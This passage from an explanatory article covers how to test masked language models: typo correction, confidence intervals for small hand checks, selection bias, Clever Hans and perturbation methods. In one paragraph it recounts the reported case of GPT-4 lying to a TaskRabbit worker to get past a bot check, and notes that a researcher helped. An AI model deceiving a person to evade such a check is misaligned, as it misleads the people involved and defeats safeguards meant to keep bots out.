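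Hu and colleagues also reversed the order, first listing all the words within two edits of the typo and then having BERT choose among them. This corrected 1,491 of the 2,075 errors, or 71.86%. In 319 sentences, BERT could not choose the right word because it was more than two edits away or missing from the word list. In the rest, BERT was right 84.91% of the time. Choosing from a short list of similar words is much easier than choosing from an open vocabulary, so 84.91% would be a misleading estimate of how well BERT fills blanks.

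Both factors also seem to matter when the typo stays visible. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, a blog post about one of OpenAI's next-word models, describes adding typos to key words in general-knowledge questions that the model had answered correctly. The author measured how predictable each key word was from context by masking it and recording the probability that BERT gave the word, and used edit distance as a rough measure of how badly the typo damaged it. GPT-3.5 got 88.8% of the altered questions right. Its accuracy fell as the key word became less predictable and as the typo became more severe.

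### How a model without letters can use spelling

BERT's input is a sequence of tokens, and the network doesn't receive the letters inside them. In principle, "wine" and "wime" could be as unrelated to it as "wine" and "gravel". But information about spelling can still reach the network in several ways.

A tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into pieces. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is a single token in the next-word models they studied, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". The pieces preserve some of the spelling, and if the typo is common enough, a model may have seen the same pieces in training where the right word belonged. But the pieces can also mislead the model, since "you" is a common word with nothing to do with age.

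An informal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small next-word model, found an attention head in the first layer that helps to join such pieces. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Asked for the meaning of "comptuer", the model answered that it means a computer. With this head switched off, it answered that the word is a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Switching off the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos. The experimenter then tested every head in turn on words with their first two letters swapped and almost no other text, and this head again had by far the largest effect. Other typos in fuller sentences may depend on other parts of the model. BERT reads in both directions and may well join pieces differently.

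Tsuji and colleagues found less specialisation in a broader test of next-word models. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", after the researchers had put a typo in the definition. The researchers identified "typo heads", whose attention changed most when a typo was present, and switched off the top 1.5%. In the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, while switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 80%. In the largest version, it fell from 95% to 67%, but switching off random heads reduced it to 33%. They ran each experiment only once, so the random selection may have included some vital heads. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that large models repair typos with a few dedicated heads.

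A typo that forms another real word, such as "form" for "from", stays a single token. To correct it, the model would need some information about which tokens have similar spellings, and its stored vectors contain some. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a separate network to spell out a token letter by letter from its vector alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. With vectors from RoBERTa-large, it spelled 31.8% of the unseen tokens perfectly. When they removed close relatives of the test tokens from the training set, so that "diver" couldn't help with "diving", the figure was 17.7%. With random vectors, it was zero.

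The vectors therefore carry information about letters, although the model never received any. RoBERTa may have learned it from word endings, from rare words split into pieces, or from misspellings in its training text. But SpellingBee can't show whether RoBERTa uses the information to repair typos. Itzhak and Levy also trained a new RoBERTa that started with vectors already containing nearly all the spellings. After 1,000 steps, it predicted masked words no better than a model that started with random vectors. Explicit spelling seems to help little with filling blanks in ordinary text, though it might still help with typos, which they didn't test.

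The random replacements in BERT's training also gave the network a little practice at correcting visible words. *Improving the quality of Persian clinical text* (2024) argues that this makes BERT particularly suitable for spell-checking, because the network learns to treat altered tokens as misspellings. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) makes a similar connection. The argument is only partly convincing, because a random replacement like "apple" for "hairy" teaches the network that a visible word can be wrong but contains no clue to the right word. The network therefore gets practice with the first factor in the formula but not the second.

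### Memorised corrections

Fine-tuning on real errors does teach a model about typos, but sometimes weakens its use of context. In *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separate a corrector's decisions into the same two parts, with a language model for the context and an error model for the typo. They suspected that fine-tuned BERT mostly memorises pairs of wrong and right characters. To test this, they divided a standard set of Chinese errors by whether each pair had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

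| Model | F1 on pairs from the training data | F1 on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, typo visible | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| BERT without fine-tuning, typo masked | 49.9 | 45.6 |

Fine-tuned BERT almost completely failed on new pairs. BERT without fine-tuning did about equally well on new pairs and on those used in fine-tuning, as expected, since the typo was masked. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because the mask marked the typo's position for the untuned model, while the fine-tuned model had to find it. But the fine-tuned model's own score fell from 64.1 to 6.3 on new pairs, so most of its success came from having been trained on the same corrections.

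The lists of top predictions showed the same problem. In one sentence, the writer had typed the word for "grade" instead of "age", which sounds the same in Chinese. Fine-tuned BERT ranked the right character first, but the rest of its top five mostly sounded like the typed character and made no sense in the sentence. A person who looked only at the top answer would have counted it as a success and could easily have concluded that the model had used the context.

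Wu and colleagues' remedy was to mask 20% of the correct characters at random during fine-tuning, so that the model had to keep using the context. On a set of legal texts, this raised the F1 score from 10.0 to 65.9 on new pairs and from 68.4 to 84.9 on familiar pairs. This comparison is fair because both versions had to find the errors themselves.

### Scrambled letters

People can read "aoccdrnig to a rscheearch" without much trouble, and according to a popular internet meme, only the first and last letters of a word matter. Two studies from 2025 tested language models on scrambled words, one to measure the effect of context alone and the other mainly that of spelling alone.

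Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked why scrambling does so little harm when it makes some words identical. "Form" and "from", for example, have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between. They collected every sentence in the British National Corpus that contained such a word, about 2.55 million, masked the word and compared the scores BERT gave to the possible originals. The right word scored highest 96.58% of the time. When they also ignored the positions of the first and last letters, so that "who" and "how" became identical too, BERT was right 97.01% of the time in 36 million sentences.

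In this test, the word itself was masked and the rest of the sentence was spelled normally, so BERT read no scrambled words. The result shows only that the context usually separates the candidates. Even that may be less impressive than 97% sounds, because many of the pairs consist of a very common word and a rare one, such as "with" and "whit", and always choosing the common word would also score well. Sperduti and Moreo don't report the score for that baseline. They did find almost no correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy on it, but this doesn't replace the baseline. BERT could do badly when the candidates were both fairly rare nouns. It chose correctly for only 39.1% of the sentences containing "spectre", where the alternative was "sceptre".

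They also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia with the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order. After fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, a model trained on this scrambled text averaged 67.5, compared with 71.2 for one trained on normal text. With four times as much training, the scrambled-text model reached 70.9. But "person" always became "peorsn", so the model could learn "peorsn" as a word in its own right and ignore the letters. The scores therefore don't mean that it learned to read scrambled words as people do.

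In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) left the scrambled words visible. They gave three of Meta's Llama models, which predict the next word, passages containing a long word with some of its inner letters out of order, such as "relatinioshp". They compared the model's vector for the last piece of the scrambled word with its vector for the correct word, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. By the final layer, the score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled and about 0.5 when all of them were. Replacing every surrounding word with an underscore changed the score very little.

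So a model may repair a visible typo almost entirely from its spelling, and a successful repair may show nothing about context. The result probably makes this seem more general than it is, because every test word had at least ten letters and hardly any other English word resembles "relatinioshp". When "from" is mistyped as "form", the spelling doesn't help, because "form" is also a word. A next-word model also has only the earlier words when it processes the scrambled one, so it has less context to use than BERT would.

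### False alarms

In all the tests with a masked typo, someone had already found the typo. Software can also use a model to find typos, by masking each word in turn and flagging the ones to which the model gives a low probability. *Type faster using RoBERTA*, a blog post from 2020, describes a hand check of this kind. The author typed sentences as fast as possible with a phone's swipe feature, which often produces a real but wrong word, and ran them through RoBERTa. The post gives full results for two sentences, "I am trying to write a text using drawer which is sometimes wing" and one that ends "go back to reach quoted and correct then". These are some of the words and their probabilities.

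| Typed word | Probability | RoBERTa's top suggestions | Probably a typo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 0.0000 | html, HTML, JavaScript | Yes |
| wing | 0.0000 | difficult, hard, tricky | Yes |
| then | 0.0001 | them, it, this | Yes |
| sometimes | 0.0004 | a, my, very | No |
| using | 0.0009 | for, book, about | No |

The post concludes that words with a probability of 0.0000 are "definitely incorrect", which is true in these two sentences. Seven of the 33 words look like mistakes. Five of them have a probability that rounds to 0.0000, and no correct word does. But this cut-off misses "then", which should be "them", and "More" at the start of a sentence, both at 0.0001. A cut-off of 0.001 catches all seven but also flags "sometimes" and "using", which are correct. The author chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so these two sentences can't show how well it would work on others.

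The suggestions are weaker than the flags. "Wing" was probably meant to be "wrong", which begins with the same letter and ends with the same two. Masking removed those letters, so RoBERTa could base its suggestions only on the context. RoBERTa gave "drawer" almost no chance, but its best suggestion for a replacement had a probability of just 0.119.

A low probability means only that a word is unexpected, and correct words often are. *An Error-Guided Correction Model for Chinese Spelling Error Correction* (2023) uses a similar rule, treating a character as probably wrong if it isn't among BERT's top *k* predictions when masked. The flags only guide a second model trained to correct errors, which may recover from a false alarm. A person who reads the flags directly has no second model to catch false alarms.

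False alarms matter because most words are correct. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people who carefully retype a printed text misspell 1–2% of the words. Suppose a passage of 1,000 words contains 20 errors, and a check flags 90% of the errors and only 5% of the correct words. It will flag 18 errors and 49 correct words, so nearly three quarters of its alarms will be false. Someone who tests the check only on typos will see that it catches 90% of them but won't see the false alarms.

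The noisy channel model reduces the problem by treating the typed word as one of the candidates. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare but real word for muscular strength. If the typist gets one word in 20 wrong, "the" is about 35 times as probable as "thew". If the typist gets only one word in 1,000 wrong, and every kind of typo becomes rarer in proportion, "thew" is more probable. The right decision depends on how careful the typist is, which we can't tell from the sentence alone. Spell-checkers also tend to replace rare correct words, such as names, with common ones, so some make a change only if the new word is more probable than the typed one by a set margin.

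Zesch, Gardner and Bexte (2025), in *Transformer-Based Real-Word Spelling Error Feedback with Configurable Confusion Sets*, measured false alarms with a masked model. They illustrate these with the sentence "People with lots of honey usually live in big houses." With "honey" masked, BERT gave "money" a probability of 0.522 and "honey" 0.00004, which correctly identifies the typo. But after they changed "honey" to "money" and masked "houses", BERT gave "cities" 0.74, so a checker that trusted BERT's first choice would have changed a correct word.

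Their solution was to compare the typed word only with words that people often confuse with it, such as "quiet" and "quite", and to flag it only if one of these was at least ten times as probable as the typed word. They used 52 groups of commonly confused words. This is a crude error model, in which a writer may type "quite" for "quiet" but never "cities" for "houses".

| Test text | Correct words flagged (%) | Errors missed (%) |
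|---|---|---|
| News sentences, with errors added by the researchers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| News, with similar numbers of examples from each group | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Real errors from Wikipedia's editing history (49 sentences) | 8.2 | 16.3 |

On the news sentences, the method made 15,960 comparisons and raised only 13 false alarms. Zesch and colleagues considered three of these clear mistakes, since in most of the others both words were possible or the sentence itself was faulty. The results were much worse on real errors, although the 8.2% false alarm rate represents four false alarms in 49 sentences. Requiring the alternative to be 100 times as probable almost eliminated false alarms on the balanced news set, but the method then missed about 8% of the errors.

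They also ran the method on nearly 19,000 sentences from learners' English exams, where nobody had marked all the errors. Of the 323 alarms they could judge, 34 (10.5%) were false. They describe this as a hundredfold increase over the 0.1% for news, but the 0.1% is the share of correct words that set off an alarm, while the 10.5% is the share of alarms that were wrong. Learners make far more of these errors than journalists do, so the method could flag correct words more often in their writing and most of its alarms could still be correct.

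## What a handful of examples can and cannot support

Suppose someone hides a word in each of ten sentences and a masked model predicts nine of the words correctly. These nine successes support three conclusions to very different degrees: that the model can fill blanks like these, that it usually does, and that it does so by working out what the sentences mean.

One success shows that a model can do something at least once, as long as the set-up didn't leak the answer and a lucky guess was unlikely. To show that the model usually succeeds, the checker has to count successes over blanks picked at random from a stated collection, such as the nouns in last month's news. To show that it succeeds by a particular means, the checker has to compare blanks where that means is available with blanks where it isn't. More successes on the same kind of blank wouldn't show this, because a model that relied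 only on associated words might produce them too.

### The arithmetic of ten trials

Assume for now that the ten blanks are a random sample and that success on one has no bearing on the others. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard choice, contains every value of *p* for which the observed result would be reasonably likely. For nine successes in ten, its lower end is 55.5%. If *p* were that low, nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is 99.7%, and if *p* were that high, nine or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the model may fail on anywhere from 0.3% to 44.5% of such blanks.

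Even a perfect score leaves a lot of room for failure. A model with failure rate *f* gets ten out of ten with probability

$$(1-f)^{10}$$

which is 5% when *f* is 0.26. A model that fails on about a quarter of all blanks will therefore still get a perfect score roughly one time in 20. To bring this limit down to 5%, the checker needs 59 successes without a failure, and to bring it down to 1%, 299.

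Many people use a simpler interval, based on the central limit theorem, that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. With ten successes out of ten, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail, and with nine out of ten it extends above 100%.

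| Result | Simple formula (%) | Clopper-Pearson (%) | Wilson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 71.4 to 108.6 | 55.5 to 99.7 | 59.6 to 98.2 |
| 10 out of 10 | 100 to 100 | 69.2 to 100 | 72.2 to 100 |
| 90 out of 100 | 84.1 to 95.9 | 82.4 to 95.1 | 82.6 to 94.5 |

Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with known success rates and found that the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 trials. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. Free software computes all three in a line or two of code.

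They also warn about questions that come in groups, such as several on one passage. The same warning applies to ten blanks in a single article. If the model has memorised the article, or if it is a weather report full of stock phrases, all ten blanks will be easy and may provide little more evidence than one. Ten blanks from ten unrelated articles provide much better evidence.

### Choosing, stopping and judging afterwards

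In most hand checks, someone picks sentences because they look interesting, rather than at random, and then shows other people the results that turned out well. Suppose a model is right on 30% of blanks and a person tries 30 of them. That person will get about nine genuine successes and can post them all. A reader who applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to nine out of nine will conclude that the success rate is at least 66%. No formula can correct this unless the person reveals how many blanks they tried.

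The writer Gwern collected poems and parodies by GPT-3, the next-word model that OpenAI released in 2020, on a web page titled *GPT 3*. Gwern estimates having read 50 to 100 poems from the earlier GPT-2 to find one worth selecting, but only three to five from GPT-3. Someone who saw one good poem from each model could not have guessed that their success rates differed at least tenfold.

Stopping when the score is high has a similar effect. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a checker plans to try up to 20 blanks but, from the fifth blank onwards, stops as soon as the score is 80% or better. The checker will report at least 80% about one time in five. If the checker always completed all 20 blanks, this would happen only 0.6% of the time.

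Knowing the answer also affects how people judge a near miss. Suppose the model sees "The nurse handed him the [MASK]" and predicts "form". A reader who knows the hidden word is "chart" will probably accept "form" as nearly the same thing. If the hidden word were "baby", the same reader might well count "form" as an error, although the model's input and output would be identical.

*Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts* (2021) describes a way to check the people who judge a model's predictions. The judges saw a passage from a clay tablet with some text missing, along with five candidates for the gap, and marked each one as plausible or not. Three candidates were the model's top predictions, one was the original wording and one was randomly chosen text. Including the last two makes it possible to measure how often the judges reject a correct answer and how often they accept a bad one.

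*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how selected examples harmed research on apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught chimpanzees to sign and wrote down their most impressive moments, such as when Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They didn't work out how often an apt pair of signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the appropriate signs.

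Summerfield and colleagues make this comparison to criticise claims that AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals of their own. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test that keeps out bots. People who tell it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing because the model couldn't. Filling blanks is very different from scheming, but a published success at it can also depend on help that readers never hear about.

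### What simpler guessers and people would score

A success rate also needs a baseline, the score a simpler method would get on the same blanks. "The" makes up about 5% of ordinary English text, so a program that always answers "the" will be right on roughly one random blank in 20. If the checker accepts any of the top five predictions, a program that always lists the five most common words will succeed about one time in six. Neither program will ever recover a rare word such as "hive", so a better baseline for rare words is a program that guesses words associated with the others in the sentence.

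Some researchers build the frequency baseline into the score. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of 508 minimal pairs in Romanian, uses a score called SLOR. For a sentence *S* of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_{\text{model}}(S) - \log P_{\text{frequency}}(S)}{n}$$

where the second term is the log probability that the same tokens would have if only their frequency mattered. With a masked model, the first term is the pseudo-log-likelihood, so SLOR is in effect the average pointwise mutual information per token. One small model, reading in both directions, preferred the right sentence in 66.0% of pairs by the plain sum of log probabilities and in 73.0% by SLOR. But simply dividing the sum by the number of tokens was enough to reach 72.6%, so the correction for frequency added very little here.

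People do worse on random blanks than one might expect. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 1997 experiment by Owens and colleagues in which eight people guessed missing words from the text on both sides. They were right 26% of the time, or about two to three times out of ten. This is a rough guide because the experiment used only eight people and one kind of text, but it makes a score of nine out of ten look suspicious. Even a model that is right on 60% of random blanks will get nine or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. A checker who sees such a score should find out whether the blanks were unusually easy or something gave the answers away.

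Shlegeris and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a different task, predicting the next token from only the text before it. Sixty people worked through random web pages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after every guess, and made 18,530 guesses in all.

| Who guessed | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 60 people, on average | 29% |
| Seven people who made over 500 guesses each | 26–32% |
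| GPT-3 | 56% |

A much smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, also beat every player. The seven most persistent players spent roughly five hours each on the game and did no better than the others, so lack of practice probably isn't the main reason the players lost. Unfamiliar tokens may be part of the reason, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

The researchers also tried to estimate people's perplexity by asking them how likely one token was compared with another. People again did worse than the models, but this result is less reliable because the estimate assumes that everyone would assign the same probabilities, and because some participants found the scoring system hard to understand.

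These results don't mean that a small model understands web pages better than people do. An earlier forum post about the experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, points out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Much of predicting tokens is guessing a writer's wording and sentence structure, which has little to do with following the content. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that models' sentence endings did not align with a large collection of people's answers in either wording or meaning. A model can therefore beat people at recovering the original word without answering as people would.

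### Clever Hans and the means of success

Hans was a German horse that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports a long series of tests from the early 1900s. The questioner knew the answer in some tests, and nobody present knew it in others. Pfungst later fitted the horse with large blinders so that it could see the questioner in only some tests.

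| Test | With the cue available | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% right when the questioner knew the number (42 tests) | 8% (49 tests) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the sum | 3 of 31 |
| Wearing large blinders | 89% right when Hans could see the questioner (56 tests) | 6% (35 tests) |

Hans the horse was responding to tiny head movements that questioners made without noticing, usually when he had tapped his hoof the right number of times. More demonstrations would only have confirmed that he usually gave the right answer under ordinary conditions. Pfungst found the cause by removing one possible cue at a time.

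His account also shows how a careless control can mislead. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, he could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen past them. Hans was right in 72% of those 39 tests. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted them as tests in which Hans could not see. That would make the horse's score without sight about 53% and suggest that Hans hardly needed to see. In another series, Hans named the day of the week correctly for four of 14 dates, but a keeper who knew those four answers was standing nearby.

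Pfungst also considered base rates. The horse Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question, so a correct "three" was very weak evidence that he understood it. A correct "the" from a language model is similarly weak evidence that it used the context. A masked model can't see the checker's face, but an article before the blank or a leftover piece of the hidden word can hint at the answer.

### Failures and successes are different evidence

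When GPT-3 users posted examples of its failures in 2020, Gwern could often find another prompt (the text given to the model) that worked. Gwern summarized this as "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", a line quoted in the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* by 18 July 2020. In the post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, another early user similarly argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

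A model can fail a test because of how it was prompted, even if it has the ability being tested. According to Gwern, GPT-3 got much better at arithmetic when people put commas in long numbers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's published score was below chance, but better prompts raised it above 70%. Gwern compares this to an IQ test, because someone can easily fail one on purpose but is unlikely to get a high score by accident.

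The argument about failures applies to masked models as well. A missing full stop or an extra space can change a prediction, and the model's answer may be as good as the original word. One failure therefore shows only that the model didn't predict that word in that text. (Bad luck in sampling is less of a concern, since a hand check normally reads the probabilities directly rather than drawing a word at random.)

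One correctly filled blank is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than one good sonnet. A model can easily get a single word right by luck, from a leaked clue or through a simple association, but it is very unlikely to write a good sonnet by accident.

A long search for a prompt that works can also introduce selection. If a model has an independent 5% chance of guessing a word under each of 50 wordings, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. Gwern thinks what matters is whether any prompt works. That is reasonable for deciding what a model can do at all, but finding out what it usually does requires counting every failure. Repeated failures across many sensible wordings are also fairly strong evidence that an ability is missing or unreliable, as in studies of negation.

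Chang and Bergen wrote *Language Model Behavior* (2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, partly to counter what they call "anecdote-driven" hype. They report that models of the same size and design perform fairly consistently on broad benchmarks but vary in their responses to specific inputs. A model's success or failure on one sentence is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next.

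### What a few examples are good for

Informal checks remain very common. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) examined what users call vibe-testing, in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers. Of the 51 people surveyed, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media and nearly half were AI experts, so the figures don't represent users in general. The researchers also used vibe-testing to choose the language models that helped with their analysis.

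Itzhak and colleagues argue that vibe-testing measures things that benchmarks miss, such as whether an answer suits a particular user's work. To test this, they had a program rewrite coding problems for four types of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. In one comparison judged from a beginner's point of view, a model won 3% of contests on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. It won 6% on rewrites that weren't tailored to the user, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. But language models stood in for the users, and two of the three judges were also the models being compared, so the experiment can't show whether real beginners would agree. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary vibe-testing is subjective and hard to compare between people.

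The best argument for checking a masked model's predictions by hand is that some problems can be found from a single example. If the model predicts "the" at every blank, there is probably a bug in the training or in the code that places the masks, and the checker can start looking for it without calculating a confidence interval. Reading predictions can also expose mislabelled test items and reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-3's trouble with numbers written without commas. A planned test can then establish how common the behaviour is.

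Summerfield and colleagues consider anecdotes useful for illustrating what a model can do and for drawing attention to risks, but they ask researchers to report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. They argue that frequency matters even for dangerous behaviour, where one instance might seem bad enough. In their example, a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, and one has to see whether it happens again to tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

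### A fairer hand check

A checker who wants to know how often a model succeeds can avoid most of these problems with an afternoon's work:

1. Choose a collection of texts, preferably published after the model's training, and take one blank from each text.
2. Pick each position with a random number generator. To test only nouns, list the nouns in the text and pick from the list.
3. Fix the number of blanks in advance and complete them all.
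4. Write down the scoring rule. It might accept only the original word as the top prediction, or any word on a list of acceptable answers drawn up beforehand.
5. Have someone else prepare the blanks, and write down your own guess for each one before seeing the model's.
6. Run the model and record its predictions and their probabilities at once.
7. Score the model, yourself and a program that always answers "the" by the same rule.
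8. Report every blank, including any you dropped and why.

In an invented example with 50 blanks, the model gets 28 right, the checker gets 13, and guessing "the" every time gets three. The model's score is 56%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 42% to 69%, so even 50 blanks give only a rough estimate. Comparing the model and the checker blank by blank is more informative. If they both got ten of the same blanks right, then the model alone got 18 and the checker alone got three. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 500 tries. The checker could reasonably conclude that the model is better than they are at recovering the original words in this kind of text.

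Pfungst followed several of the same rules. He ran enough trials to make chance an unlikely explanation, alternated tests with and without the cue so that unfamiliar conditions would not confuse the horse, recorded results immediately and kept those that didn't fit. The computer scientist Ernest Davis followed the rule about reporting everything when testing GPT-3 with a prompt that allowed it to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions and "I don't know" to hard ones. Davis listed every question run with that prompt, so readers can see that GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to sensible questions and "I don't know" to several easy ones. Davis also disclosed that the list leaves out results from trying some of the questions with another prompt.

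## Changing the surrounding words to see what the prediction depends on

A single probability doesn't show which visible words produced it, so the checker has to change the sentence and run the model again. Suppose a masked language model gives "ball" a probability of 0.72 in "The goalkeeper dived to her left but missed the [MASK]". The likely clues are "goalkeeper" and "missed".

### Editing the sentence by hand

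The simplest edit replaces one possible clue at a time. The figures here are invented.

| Change to the sentence | Probability of "ball" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| "left" becomes "right" | 0.71 |
| "goalkeeper" becomes "woman" | 0.30 |
| "missed" becomes "thanked" | 0.01 |

Both "goalkeeper" and "missed" matter in this example. Changing "left" to "right" is a control because it shouldn't affect the answer. If the prediction changed a lot after that edit, it would mean that the prediction shifts with almost any edit.

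Replacing a word also adds a clue. If "woman" replaces "goalkeeper", the probability of "ball" could fall partly because a woman who dives may be in a swimming pool. Deleting "goalkeeper" would leave "The dived to her left", which is ungrammatical. Masking the word avoids both problems, because the mask token fills the position without suggesting a particular word.

To test whether a model uses word order, the checker can swap two nouns, such as "dogs" and "cat" in the earlier sentence about the dogs that chased the cat. If the model's prediction changes from "were" to "was", it must have used word order.

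In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) rearranged sentences on a larger scale than Ettinger had with English test items. They masked one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and counted how often mBERT, a BERT trained on 104 languages, predicted exactly that word.

| Rearrangement | English words moved (%) | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in Russian (%) |
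|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9 | 27.6 |
| Shuffle nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 16 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Swap words with their grammatical dependents, such as a verb and its object | 46 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Shuffle everything | 91 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Swapping grammatically related words reduced accuracy more than shuffling the content words did, but it also moved almost three times as many English words, so the comparison is weak evidence about grammar. The Russian result is more surprising because Russian word endings mark who did what to whom. Scrambled Russian therefore keeps more of its grammar than scrambled English, yet accuracy still fell almost to zero. The model may depend on word order even where the language doesn't require it, or it may just perform badly on jumbled text. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling both removes the order and makes the text ill-formed. Swapping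 two nouns avoids this problem if the result is still a normal sentence.

Cutting the text short shows how far away the useful clues are. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, did this with next-word models, starting from the last word before the gap and adding one earlier token at a time. They compared the model's list of probabilities after *c* tokens, *P<sub>c</sub>*, with its list after the longest available text, *P*<sub>full</sub>, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

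$$D_c = \sum_{w} P_{\text{full}}(w) \log \frac{P_{\text{full}}(w)}{P_c(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. The importance of the token *c* places back is *D*<sub>*c*−1</sub> − *D<sub>c</sub>*, the amount by which adding that token reduces the divergence.

In one of their passages, an owl swoops through a dining room and the text later says that a guest is "mortally afraid of [birds]". With a shorter stretch that left out the owl, the top predictions included "them", "Harry" and "spiders". The model's output changed sharply once the text reached back to "owl" and "swoop". (The passage comes from a *Harry Potter* book, so memory may have contributed.)

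A high score means only that a token adds information beyond what the words nearer the gap provide. If "owl" appeared twice, the nearer one would get the higher score. For most types of word, the loss levelled off after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Names, the exception, were the hardest words to predict from short contexts but were easier than ordinary nouns once the model had 162 tokens or more.

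Distance itself can also weaken a clue. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave masked diffusion models ten examples of a rule, such as "choose the adjective", among 40 irrelevant examples. The models applied the rule best when the ten examples were close to the masked answer, wherever in the text the answer was. If a clue stops helping when a checker moves it further away, this shows something about how far away the model can use a clue, but it doesn't show that the clue is irrelevant.

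### Masking a second word

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, turned these edits into a routine that needs no judgement about which clues to try. It masks word *i* and records the vector that BERT computes there. Then it masks word *j* as well and measures how far the vector at *i* has moved:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x_{\setminus\{i\}})_i,\; H(x_{\setminus\{i,j\}})_i\big)$$

Here *H* is BERT's vector at position *i* and *d* is the distance between the two vectors. If a word has several pieces, the routine masks them all. Repeating this for every pair of words produces a grid of effects. In a sentence with the phrase "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", masking "media" changed the prediction for "transitions" far more than masking "on" did. Both words are next to "transitions", but only "media" forms a grammatical unit with it.

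To see whether this holds in general, Wu and colleagues built a grammatical tree for each sentence from its grid and compared it with the tree linguists had drawn. In such a tree, every word except one attaches to another word, called its head. On a set of 1,000 sentences, the method found the right head for 41.7% of words. A BERT with random weights got 10.2%, but a rule that attached each word to the next one got 35.0%. Ignoring the direction of the links raised the scores to 52.1% for the method and 39.9% for the next-word rule.

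Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the drop in the true word's probability instead of the distance between vectors. This is closer to what someone checking by hand would measure, and it scored 34.1%, slightly worse than the next-word rule. They reply that BERT's own structure need not match one designed by linguists, and that their scores are a lower limit on what BERT has learned. That is a fair argument, but it means we can't tell from the grid how much grammar BERT uses. Some mismatches were also matters of convention, such as whether "on" or "Sunday" heads the phrase "on Sunday".

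Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, used similar measures to test particular patterns of English in RoBERTa. Their global affinity is the probability that the model gives to the actual word when only that word is masked:

$$P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i\}}(w_i)$$

This is the number that a hand checker already reads. Local affinity measures how much the whole list of predictions at position *i* changes when position *j* is masked too:

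$$a_{i,j} = \text{JSD}\big(P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i\}},\; P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i,j\}}\big)$$

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

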